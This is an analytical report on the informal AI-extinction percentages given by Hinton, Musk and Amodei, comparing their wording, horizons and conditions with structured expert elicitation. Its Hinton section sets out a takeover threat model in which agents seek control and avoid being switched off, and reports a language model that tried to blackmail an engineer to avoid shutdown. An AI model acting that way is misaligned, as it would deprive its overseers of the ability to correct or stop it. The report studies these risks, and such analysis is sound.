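# Spoken Percentages of AI Catastrophe: What Hinton, Musk and Amodei Said and How Their Figures Were Used

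## What separates a spoken risk figure from a formal estimate?

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence leading to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Speakers differ on what counts as "doom". Since 2023, interviewers have asked many AI scientists and company heads for their figure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, puts the three best-known answers side by side. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning computer scientist, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, has put the risk as high as 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said 25 percent.

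Amodei gave that figure on stage in Washington in September 2025, when Jim VandeHei, who runs the news site Axios, asked for his p(doom) number. "I really hate that term," Amodei said. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75 percent.

It is hard to say what outcome Amodei's 25 percent refers to. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but "really, really badly" could also include a permanent dictatorship, or a war that most people survive. The published account has no date by which the bad outcome would have to happen. It also does not show whether Amodei was assuming that someone builds superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) or allowing for the chance that nobody does. The two percentages add up to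 100, which leaves no room for a mediocre future, so they look more like a rough division of hopes and fears than a calculation.

Amodei's answer is a spoken figure, a percentage given in an interview, on a podcast or on a stage without a published method. A formal estimate gives the probability of a defined event within a defined period and comes with a stated method that others can inspect.

### From a forum comment to the interview stage

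The term "p(doom)" is much older than the interviews. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning. He used it sceptically, expecting organisations that warn of doom to attract money in proportion to how likely doom looks, and therefore to promote a high p(doom).

For years "p(doom)" was shorthand among forum regulars and AI researchers. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and Hinton began to warn about the technology. That July, ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) described it as a question that experts had lately been asking one another. Isaac King, who shared the worry about AI, objected to the phrase in *Stop talking about p(doom)* in January 2024. He complained that it had become a sign of group membership. People worried about AI celebrated when someone powerful used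 it, and some offered a high number to start a conversation. King thought this was bad for honest discussion of the probabilities. In June 2025 Crouse still had to explain the term to readers of a technology site, in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, as a phrase "once considered a dark joke".

The general public encountered an informal risk figure in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew more than 110 million views. His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Axios observed that inside a laboratory such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside heard it as they would hear a failure rate for an aircraft.

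### What a percentage can mean

Sometimes a probability is an observed frequency. A commuter who gives the morning bus a 20 percent chance of being late may have recorded it as late on 20 of the last 100 mornings.

Other probabilities come from a model. When a weather service gives a 20 percent chance of rain tomorrow, it may have simulated the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points and found rain in a fifth of the runs. Although tomorrow's weather is still unknown, meteorologists can examine and correct the model's structure.

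A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The unsigned explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of a spectator who thinks team A has a 20 percent chance of winning a sports match, although the two teams have never met and there are no past results to count. For that spectator, a bet on team A at 4 to 1 is fair, because a one-in-five chance of winning four units balances a four-in-five chance of losing one. The explainer adds that such numbers can change with whatever the person is thinking about, even without new information. Numbers can still reveal disagreements that words hide, since "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below 1 percent to one speaker and below 20 percent to another.

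Human extinction has never happened, so there is no frequency to observe. Our survival for many thousands of years doesn't show that the rate is low, either. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), a short paper in *Nature* about physical accidents that could destroy the Earth, explains why. Observers exist only in places that have escaped destruction, so they would see a clean record whether such catastrophes were common or rare.

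The paper then corrects for this bias and derives an upper limit of one such catastrophe per billion years, with 99.9 percent confidence. So a model can supply a probability for something nobody has witnessed. But the limit covers only "exogenous" catastrophes, which originate outside human activity, so it does not apply to a machine that people build. A model of AI catastrophe would need its own inputs, such as how soon superintelligence arrives and how hard it is to control, and at present those inputs are largely credences too. When Hinton, Musk or Amodei names a percentage in conversation, it is most naturally read as a credence. Even The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, which criticizes p(doom) as "pseudo-scientific", describes it as a way for people to express the strength of a belief.

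### Five questions to ask of any figure

Two credences are comparable only if they concern the same claim. King's complaint was that p(doom) can stand for a dozen or more different claims, with wildly different probabilities. Five questions sort out most of the confusion:

1. Which event is the probability about?
2. By when would it have to happen?
3. On what condition does the figure hold?
4. By what method did the speaker reach it?
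5. Whose view is it, the speaker's own or a blend with other people's?

Unclear definitions of the event cause the most trouble. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe, people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it, and a speaker may mean one or both. Speakers may also mean different outcomes. A reader who replied to King gave the example of Alice and Bob, who both expect AI to take power away from humanity but doubt that it will kill everyone. Alice puts the chance of doom at 90 percent because she counts the loss of power, while Bob puts it at 5 percent because he counts only extinction. Their figures are 85 points apart, though they expect much the same future. *Taboo P(doom)*, a LessWrong post, points out that extinction and disempowerment plausibly call for different countermeasures, so a figure that combines them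 is a poor guide to action even for someone who accepts it.

The same opinion about the danger can produce figures that differ several-fold, depending on the horizon, the period within which the event would have to happen. A steady risk of 1 percent a year would come to about 10 percent over a decade and about 63 percent over a century. King distinguished AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years from AI doing so within 80 to 200 years, and noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time. Hubinger's figure is clearer than most because he gave both an event (extinction) and a horizon (a decade).

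A condition is whatever a speaker assumes to be true when giving a probability. If someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance that superintelligence will be built, and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe once it exists, then the chance of catastrophe by that route is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. Either 50 or 20 could be reported as that person's p(doom). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, made his conditions explicit in September 2026. He expected a permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and added that in that case most people could die.

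Hidden conditions also affect surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a large survey of AI researchers partly because some questions told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Estimates also depend on what people do about the danger. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that the probability might be far lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts. On this view, a percentage given without such conditions makes the risk look fixed.

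Method means how the number was produced. A speaker may arrive at "20 percent" by multiplying several probabilities together or by feel. Method also includes elicitation, which is how an interviewer or researcher gets a probability from a person, including how the question is worded. When VandeHei asked Amodei about p(doom), Amodei rejected the term and answered in his own words, so the question alone doesn't show what his answer was about.

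King distinguished a person's "inside view", which rests on the arguments as that person sees them, from their ultimate probability, which may also give weight to other informed people who disagree. Someone whose own reasoning points to 60 percent, and who gives equal weight to a colleague at 10 percent, ends up at 35 percent. That person could honestly report either 60 or 35, depending on which view they were asked for. Hinton is the leading example of this difference. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that collects such statements, quotes him in 2024 putting the risk at "more than 50 percent", well above the range usually attributed to him.

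### How a structured elicitation works

Researchers making a formal estimate settle most of the procedure before anyone gives a number. They write down the question, ask several judges for probabilities and reasons, set a rule for pooling the probabilities into one, and keep a record that outsiders can check. Researchers in food safety, ecology and other fields have worked this way for years when they lacked data for urgent decisions. The *Review of SEE guidelines* (SEE stands for structured expert elicitation) lists several established procedures, including the Classical Model, a Delphi method from the European Food Safety Authority, and the IDEA protocol.

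IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The protocol grew out of Australian work on biosecurity and was later tested in full in a forecasting tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence services began in 2011. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest description.

In a formal estimate, the organisers first write questions that specify details such as time, place and units. At least two subject specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check them for ambiguity and bias. The organisers then recruit a varied panel of about 10 to 20 people rather than the single most eminent expert, because age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are very poor guides to who will judge well. The best guide is a person's record on closely related questions, but such records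 are seldom available. The weak link between eminence and judgement matters for spoken figures because much of their authority comes from the speaker's fame.

Panel members first work without consulting one another, though they may use any source and talk to anyone outside the panel. For the probability of a single event, each person privately gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it, and starting with the extremes makes them look for evidence on both sides. When the question asks for a quantity, such as a population or a date, each person also says how sure they are that the truth lies within their range. The analyst then rescales every range to a common level of confidence. If someone is 50 percent sure of a range that reaches 40 units below the best guess, the 80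 percent version reaches 40 × 80/50, or 64 units below.

The panel next sees everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower, and helps uncover differences in how people read the question. Nobody has to agree. Each person then privately gives a second set of numbers, and the analyst averages the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately. The final report shows the individual answers beside the averages, so readers can see how much the panel disagreed.

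In one exercise, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef in the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the members answered 0.50 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After a discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. An average of p(doom) figures from a handful of celebrities can be distorted in the same way, and there is no discussion stage in which to correct it.

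Wider evidence for the procedure comes from *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), which found that pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones and that discussion helped remove ambiguity in the wording. The pooling rule is less well supported. Large studies drawing on 73 sets of expert judgements found that averaging people's ranges performed poorly against a more elaborate method, which fits a probability distribution to each person's answers and then combines the distributions. The guide still uses the simple average because it is quick, makes fewer assumptions and is easy for participants to understand.

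The starfish estimates could be checked against a later count, but nobody could check an estimate of extinction that way. A formal estimate of AI catastrophe would therefore still consist of experts' degrees of belief, though readers could see the question, the reasons and the spread of opinion. Hemming and colleagues accept that a structured procedure does not guarantee accuracy, and that in most cases where people need expert judgement there is no way to check the answer. For such cases, they advise trying the experts on carefully made test questions first. The results can show how well someone handles probabilities on questions that have answers, but they are only indirect evidence about the same person's figure for human extinction.

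## How did Geoffrey Hinton arrive at 10 to 20 percent?

Hinton explained his figure most fully in a question-and-answer session at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR posted the recording in June 2024. He said he actually thought the existential risk was "more than 50%", but didn't say so because other people thought it was less. He gave 10 to 20 percent as a plausible figure that allowed for "the opinions of everybody I know".

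This resembles the second round of a structured elicitation, but Hinton revised his estimate in his head and did not list the other people or their estimates.

### The record from 2023 to 2025

At first Hinton avoided giving a number. In March 2023, some weeks before he left Google, Brook Silva-Braga of CBS asked him about the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity" and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton answered "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and said it was "not inconceivable".

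In May, the interviewer for The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023) asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, and he replied, "I don't want to give a number." When pressed, he offered 50 percent, for a reason that had little to do with AI. Paraphrasing the philosopher Blaise Pascal "in a very sloppy way", he said that anyone who faces two alternatives and understands very little about them should say 50 percent. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If there are three outcomes (people die out, people survive under machine rule, people stay in charge), the principle assigns each a probability of one third.

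In 2023 or 2024, Hinton gave a figure of 10 percent. The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* describes it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome for humanity".

Two weeks before the METR recording, BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) reported that Hinton gave "a 50-50 chance" that AI would become more intelligent than people within 20 years. This figure concerns only how capable AI becomes, and a very capable AI might do no harm, so it isn't an estimate of risk. In December 2024 he gave BBC radio a figure of 10 to 20 percent, which the Irish Examiner reported as the chance of human extinction within three decades.

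Silva-Braga interviewed Hinton again in April 2025, and this time they talked about AI taking control. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, quotes Hinton as saying the probability was very likely more than 1 percent and very likely less than 99. Hinton then gave 10 to 20 percent, said he happened to agree with Musk, and called the figure a "wild guess".

Three months later, the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Hinton by video link at a conference in Geneva. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), which runs the two speakers together in places, Thompson supplied the number. He said he believed Hinton had put the risk of "something catastrophic happening to humanity" at about 20 percent in the next 20 years, and asked if that was correct. "More or less, yes," Hinton said, adding that such numbers were "all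 just gut feelings" and that there was no really good way to estimate them. A few sentences later, the two agreed that this meant a 20 percent chance of AI devouring everybody.

In the Fortune article *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, Rogelberg (2026) gives 10 to 20 percent as the chance of AI wiping out humans if superintelligence has already arrived. The article is an updated version of one from August 2025.

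| Date and setting | Figure | Event | Horizon or condition | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | 0 to 100 percent | AI wipes out humanity | None | "Not inconceivable" |
| May 2023, The Spectator | 50 percent | AI wipes out billions of people | None | Did not want to give a number |
| 2023 or 2024, later press reports | 10 percent | Catastrophic outcome for humanity | Apparently 30 years | Second-hand |
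| June 2024, METR | More than 50 percent (own view); 10 to 20 percent (blend) | "Existential threat" | None in the remark | Did not usually state his own view |
| December 2024, BBC radio | 10 to 20 percent | Human extinction | 30 years | Event and horizon from press reports |
| April 2025, CBS | 10 to 20 percent | AI takes control | None | "Wild guess" |
| July 2025, Geneva | 20 percent | Catastrophe, then everyone's death | 20 years | "Gut feelings" |
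| August 2025, Fortune | 10 to 20 percent | AI wipes out humans | Once superintelligence exists | Reporter's wording |

From June 2024 Hinton gave nearly the same number in public, although the questions covered different enough outcomes and periods that his answers should have differed. A takeover must be at least as likely as an extinction that follows from one, because AI could take control and leave people alive. Likewise, the risk over 30 years must be at least as large as the risk over 20.

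### Did he rise from 10 or fall from 50?

Journalists have given two conflicting accounts of how Hinton's estimate changed. In one, he became more worried and raised it from 10 percent to between 10 and 20 percent. The Irish Examiner gave this account in December 2024, saying that he had "shortened the odds" and linking the change to progress that was "much faster" than expected. In the other account, he became less worried and lowered his estimate from 50 percent.

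Hinton may well have raised his estimate, but not in December 2024. He had already given 10 to 20 percent at METR six months earlier. Any increase from an earlier 10 percent came before then and was modest, since 10 percent is still the bottom of the new range.

The evidence that Hinton's estimate fell is weaker. In May 2023 he reluctantly gave 50 percent, which he thought was the right figure for someone who knows almost nothing. His 50-50 estimate in June 2024 was about AI outsmarting people. At METR he said his own view was that the existential risk was above 50 percent, but in the same answer he gave 10 to 20 percent to take account of other people's views, so the two figures don't show that his opinion changed over time. None of his statements from before 2024 gives his own view firmly enough to show whether it had gone up or down.

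### The case for concern

Hinton has explained his change of mind several times, most technically in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). For 50 years he had assumed that AI would improve as it became more like the brain. In early 2023 he was trying to work out how analogue hardware could run a large language model on 30 watts, about what a brain uses, instead of megawatts. The work convinced him that digital computers had an advantage no brain could match.

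Neural networks have an advantage over people because they can be copied. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a network and give each a different part of the data. Each copy works out how its connection strengths should change, and the copies average those changes, so every copy learns from what all of them have seen. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences. Hinton told the Geneva audience that a sentence carries on the order of 100 bits, while a model with a trillion connection strengths can share trillions of bits. He concluded that AI would overtake people sooner than he had thought, and that it might be a better form of intelligence.

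A more capable machine is dangerous only if it acts against people, and Hinton argues that it might do so because of the sub-goals it sets itself. An AI agent asked to get someone from Europe to North America has to work out that they must first reach an airport. Any agent that can set sub-goals like this will learn that getting more control helps with nearly every task, even if nobody built in a wish for power. Hinton told The Spectator that a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon for its mother to pick up is learning the same lesson. The agent also has a reason to stay on, because it can't finish a task if someone switches it off.

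He also argues from competition. He told BNN Bloomberg that the slightly more self-interested of two chatbots will grab more data centres to make itself smarter, and will then outcompete the other. So even if most AI systems had no interest in power, the few that did could come to dominate.

Hinton also doubts that people could keep such a system in check. He says he knows of only one example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. Even that doesn't reassure him much, because the mother can't bear the baby's crying and cares about its welfare, and the two are much closer in intelligence than people and a superintelligence would be. ZME Science condensed the point into a subheading, "We're the three-year-olds in this relationship". In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* he is blunter, and sees no chance of people keeping control if AI systems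 "want control".

A probability above 50 percent is unsurprising if superintelligent AI will probably arrive, will tend to seek control and cannot be stopped once it does. The hope is that developers can train AI to care about people. In 2024 Hinton told Thompson that a very intelligent system should be able to avoid obvious harms and that developers should train it to be "interested in human interests". By 2025 he was proposing to give AI something like a maternal instinct, with people as the babies. His private figure therefore depends heavily on whether developers can do this, and he has not given a separate probability that they can.

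Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejects an earlier step in the argument. In Geneva, Thompson relayed LeCun's view that current systems learn mostly from text, lack a model of the world and can't plan, and that developers would have to design bad intentions into them. Hinton replied that the systems were improving in all those respects, and he pointed to a language model that had tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, although nobody had trained it to do that. The example supports his claim that self-preservation can emerge by itself. It is weaker evidence that a much more capable system, built by people who know about the problem, would still behave that way.

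The comparison with animals and babies is weaker than it looks, because evolution gave people and animals their interests before anyone tried to control them. An AI system gets its goals from training, so its builders have a chance to shape those goals. No animal had that chance with a more intelligent animal. Hinton needs the sub-goal argument to explain why the builders might fail. Without it, the scarcity of examples of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones mostly shows that the situation is new.

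### From the argument to a percentage

On CBS in 2025, before guessing 10 to 20 percent, Hinton said that "pretty much all the experts" would accept that the chance of AI taking over lies between 1 and 99 percent. Exceptions include LeCun, who has put his p(doom) below 0.01 percent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put his above 99.9 percent. Hinton's claim is probably right for most of the field, and it is enough to show that nobody should dismiss the risk. But the range is equally consistent with a 2 percent chance and a 98 percent chance. He offered no argument for narrowing it to 10 to 20 percent, and "wild guess" is a fair description of that estimate.

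In June 2024 Hinton gave AI a 50 percent chance of becoming more intelligent than people within 20 years. If a takeover requires such an AI, the chance of one in those 20 years cannot exceed 50 percent. His own figure of "more than 50%" must therefore cover a longer period or assume that such an AI exists. If it assumes that, and the figure is, for example, 60 percent, the chance of a takeover within 20 years is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. Part of the gap between his private and public figures could therefore exist because they are for different questions, although he attributed it to other people's opinions.

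He also came to expect superintelligence sooner. Lofthouse (2024), in *We might be doomed, but it’s not a new idea*, reports that Hinton began 2023 thinking the threat was several decades away and no longer thought so by February 2024. In April 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*, he expected superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of 10 or less. (Nolan reports the ten years as applying to AI with humanlike abilities, which is a lower bar.)

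If Hinton had calculated his risk figure from separate parts, this change should have raised it. For example, a 50 percent chance of superintelligence and a 30 percent chance of disaster once it exists give a total risk of 15 percent. If the chance of superintelligence rises to 90 percent and nothing else changes, the total risk becomes 27 percent. Hinton still said 10 to 20 percent. He may have become more hopeful about controlling AI, or his colleagues may have. Or he may never have calculated the range, as the phrase "gut feelings" suggests.

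### How much weight did he give his own view?

Hinton has not said how much he let other people's opinions move him, but an example shows how he could have blended them with his own. The inputs are invented, and the arithmetic is this report's, not Hinton's. Suppose his own view is exactly 50 percent, everyone else's is 5 percent, and the result is 15 percent, the middle of his range.

The simplest pooling rule is a weighted average of the probabilities. If *w* is the weight on Hinton's own view, the rest of the weight, 1 − *w*, goes to the others:

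0.50*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*) = 0.15

The solution is *w* = 0.10/0.45, or about 22 percent. He would be treating himself as one voice among four or five equals.

Another rule averages log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50 percent is 1 to 1, 5 percent is 1 to 19, and 15 percent is 3 to 17. The natural logarithms of those odds are 0, −2.94 and −1.73. The rule averages the logarithms and then turns the result back into a probability:

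0 × *w* + (−2.94)(1 − *w*) = −1.73

Now 1 − *w* is about 0.59, and Hinton's own view has about 41 percent of the weight.

The answers differ because log-odds measure distance by the ratio between odds. On that scale, going from 5 percent down to 1 percent is about as big a step as going from 50 percent down to 16. A low estimate therefore lowers the result a lot, so Hinton's view needs more weight to keep the result at 15 percent.

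The ends of his range allow an even wider spread of weights. If the result is 10 percent, his own view has 11 percent of the weight in a plain average and 25 percent in an average of log-odds. If the result is 20 percent, those weights are 33 and 53 percent. So someone who says "10 to 20 percent" could be giving his own judgement little weight, or slightly more than everyone else's combined.

Neither rule is always right. Averaging log-odds gives more influence to people who are nearly certain, which improves the combined estimate if they have good evidence and worsens it if they are overconfident. It also makes the estimate very sensitive to what Hinton believes other people think. Earlier in the METR session, he attributed 99.999 percent to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky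 co-wrote, says that figure is wrong and calls such confidence "insane".

That mistake could matter a lot. If Yudkowsky is at 99.999 percent and LeCun at 0.01 percent, their plain average is 50 percent and their log-odds average is 76 percent. If Yudkowsky is at 95 percent instead, the plain average falls only to 47.5 percent, but the log-odds average falls to 4 percent. Nothing suggests that Hinton made calculations like these, but anyone who blends opinions informally has to remember them correctly and decide how much weight to give the extreme ones.

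### What deferring to colleagues gains and hides

Hinton had good reasons to take other people's views into account. Pooled judgements did well in the exercises that Hemming and colleagues studied, and a common way to score forecasts shows part of the reason. The score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

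If one person says 50 percent, another says 5 percent and there is no catastrophe, their scores are 0.25 and 0.0025, which average 0.126. The average of their forecasts, 27.5 percent, would score 0.076. If there is a catastrophe, their scores average 0.576 and the average forecast scores 0.526. In both cases the average forecast does better than a person picked at random from the two would do on average. It does worse than the closer of the two, but nobody knows beforehand who that will be. Hinton also had some reason to be modest about his own foresight, because his forecast of when AI would take over reading medical scans was much too early.

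Pooling estimates helps most when people make different mistakes, which makes "everybody I know" an odd panel. Hinton said in 2024 that he and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, had very similar views about the dangers. He told The Spectator that his former student Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, was "quite concerned". Other acquaintances ran companies with a commercial interest in not sounding alarmed. These people had read much the same research and had often talked to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. It is hard to say whether the group's estimates were biased upward or downward.

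Deferring to colleagues can also mean giving a good argument too little weight. Hinton worked on neural networks through decades when most of the industry had given up on them, and he was right. In the 2024 conversation with Thompson, he said of an unpopular belief about the mind, "I'm always very happy in that position." If his insight about digital copies is sound and his colleagues haven't absorbed it, he discards much of what he knows by moving most of the way towards their estimates. If they have considered it and still disagree, he should probably move that far. Readers can't tell from the published figure which is true.

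Hinton told the METR audience that his figure blended his own view with other people's, but CBS viewers could not have known this. In the remarks that Nolan quotes, he spoke of "agreeing" with Musk, which made 10 to 20 percent sound like his personal conclusion, and in Geneva he accepted 20 percent without mentioning anyone else's opinion. He did warn the CBS and Geneva audiences that the number was soft. But from "wild guess" and "gut feelings" a listener would learn only that the truth could lie on either side of the figure, not that Hinton's own estimate was, or had recently been, more than twice as high. His own view may have come down by 2025, leaving him nothing to disclose, but he didn't say so in either interview.

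*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* prints only the higher figure from Hinton's METR answer, as his personal estimate, and Axios gives only the lower one. Both report his words accurately, but a reader who saw just one would badly misjudge either his own opinion or the figure he was willing to stand behind in public.

Leaving out Hinton's private estimate also misleads other experts who want to learn from him. A colleague at 5 percent who gives Hinton's opinion equal weight would move to 27.5 percent using his private 50, but only to 10 percent using his public 15. Hinton had already adjusted the public figure for the opinions of people like that colleague, so averaging it with the colleague's own estimate counts the sceptical views twice. The IDEA protocol guards against this by having experts give their first estimates privately.

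## What has Elon Musk's 10 to 20 percent referred to?

In March 2024, Musk spoke in a session on the "Great AI Debate" at the Abundance Summit, a conference run by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. "I think there's some chance that it will end humanity," he said, adding that he would "probably agree with Geoff Hinton" on the odds. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* gives those odds as 10 to 20 percent and notes that Musk did not explain his method. In April 2025, Hinton in turn told CBS that he happened to agree with Musk.

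Musk gave about the same odds at least three more times over the following year. In July 2026 The Economist asked whether he still believed them.

| Date and setting | Figure | Event | Horizon | Reason given for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, Abundance Summit | 10 to 20 percent | AI ends humanity | None quoted | Agreement with Hinton |
| October 2024, Riyadh investment conference | 10 to 20 percent | AI "goes bad" | End of the decade, in one reporter's wording | None quoted |
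| February 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | 20 percent | "Annihilation" | None quoted | None quoted |
| March 2025, Ted Cruz's podcast | 20 percent, "maybe 10" | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 5 to 10 years | None |
| July 2026, The Economist | "Not zero" (the interviewer quoted 10 to 20 percent) | Killer robots wipe out humanity | 10 years, in the interviewer's wording | None |

### From ending humanity to going bad

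Musk spoke by video at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Riyadh, where Diamandis again interviewed him. Quartz quotes Musk as saying that AI was "most likely going to be great" but that there was some chance, "which could be, 10 to 20%, that it goes bad". An AI that caused mass unemployment or a war would have gone bad without ending humanity, so this figure covers a much wider range of outcomes than the one he gave in March.

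Quartz also reported that AI could go bad "by the end of the decade", but Musk's sentence about the risk has no deadline. The date seems to come from another part of the conversation, in which Diamandis asked about Musk's forecast that AI could be as capable as 8 billion people by then.

On Rogan's podcast the following February, Musk gave a figure for a narrower event. Rogan had asked whether AI might help with engineering problems such as heat shields. Sportskeeda quotes Musk as putting the good outcome at 80 percent, with "only 20% chance of annihilation", and saying the future would be "either super awesome or super bad". The bad possibilities he mentioned included an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering someone.

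Such a regime would be horrific, but most people would survive it. Since 80 and 20 add up to 100, the 20 percent must include the chance of tyranny, unless Musk was joking about the nanny AI or thought it too unlikely to count. If tyranny is included, the chance of annihilation alone would be lower than 20 percent.

Less than three weeks later Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, asked Musk how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". In a column for The Spectator, Damian Reilly quotes Musk as answering "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", in five to ten years. The transcript from Singju Post has only "Likely, maybe 10%" and "Actually 10 years". Reilly's version of the figure is probably right, because in both the transcript and later accounts Musk went on to say that the glass was "80 to 90% full", which fits a risk of 10 to 20 percent rather than a flat 10.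 The transcript has no similar evidence to settle the time horizon, but ten years is the outer limit in both versions.

This is the clearest of Musk's statements, with an event and a horizon, although the event was in Cruz's words. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the others. Killer robots are only one way for AI to end humanity, and ending humanity is only one way for AI to go bad. For anyone with consistent probabilities:

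P(robots kill everyone within 10 years) ≤ P(AI ends humanity at any time) ≤ P(AI goes bad at any time)

All three can be 10 to 20 percent only if nearly all the danger comes from robots and falls within the next ten years. Musk could believe that, as he told Cruz that AI would be smarter than the smartest human in ten years and that there would ultimately be billions of humanoid robots. But he has never argued that the danger ends after a decade, or that AI without robots would be nearly harmless.

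A simpler explanation is that Musk has a general feeling that AI will probably turn out very well but might turn out very badly, and gives the same odds whatever the question. In another conversation, which PolitiQuote transcribes, he presented the number as one he remembered giving before: "I think I said I think it's 80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome". He described the remaining 10 percent as a situation "like Terminator".

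### A range, its top and its bottom

Reporters at the Riyadh conference reduced his range to a single figure, but chose different ends of it. The National's *'There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad'* (2024) used the top of the range in its headline. AGBI's *Leaders all agree* (2024) reported that Musk saw a 90 percent chance of AI being good for humanity, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk, half the National's figure.

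Musk rounds in the same way. He gave Rogan 20 percent with no lower end, and gave Cruz 20 and then 10. In his remark about the glass, he reduced a range to a single number within one sentence, saying that "80 to 90% full" meant "like 80% likely" that everyone would enjoy extreme prosperity. This hardly matters for a rough guess, but 10 percent and 20 percent are very different risks to anyone who takes the figure as a measurement. Cruz was still repeating the figure on television in September 2026.

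### What he said in 2026

Musk didn't give a figure in the most recent entry in the table, though it is often reported as a fifth estimate. In the transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded him of the 10 to 20 percent he had given Cruz and asked if he had changed his view. He replied that he still thought there was risk and that it was "not zero". He said he had come to a "philosophical conclusion", to look on the bright side.

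She asked again, directly this time, whether he still saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would end humanity. Musk answered that in the long run everyone is dead. He described the heat death of the universe, in which everything gradually cools into a thin grey soup, and concluded that life is "all about the journey, because the destination is terrible".

He neither repeated the figure nor withdrew it, since "not zero" would be true of a risk of 1 percent or of 60 percent. The summary attached to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a second transcript of the interview, describes him as maintaining the 10 to 20 percent figure, although only the interviewer mentions it in the transcript itself. Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, also presents it as the assessment Musk offered in the interview. The Economist was more careful with its own material, and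 its *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* contains no percentage for the risk.

### Losing control is not the bad outcome

Minton Beddoes also asked whether people would still be in control in ten years. Musk thought it unlikely. He said that AI would by then be further above people in intelligence than people are above chimpanzees, and that it was hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge. When she reminded him of an old remark that people would be "pet Labradors at the best", he said Labradors are "pretty happy creatures".

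Many people who worry about AI consider a permanent loss of control a catastrophe in itself. Musk expects it to happen but still thinks the most likely result is "an age of amazing abundance". If he counted the loss of control as doom, his figure would have to be above 50 percent. His 10 to 20 percent therefore makes most sense as the chance that the machines turn out hostile or oppressive once they are in charge.

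A warning Musk gave in 2024 also sounds more ominous than it was. Dixit (2024), in *'What's the point...'*, reports that at the Cannes Lions advertising festival that June, Musk foresaw a possible "existential crisis of meaning". He had made the same point at the Viva Technology conference in May, where, according to Fortune (2026), he wondered whether life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better. He repeated it to Cruz, calling fulfilment "the challenge" in a world of nearly free goods, just before they discussed killer robots. This crisis is existential in the philosopher's sense and would arise in a future where AI succeeds and people have all they want, so it is not part of the risk that humanity ends.

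### Who was agreeing with whom?

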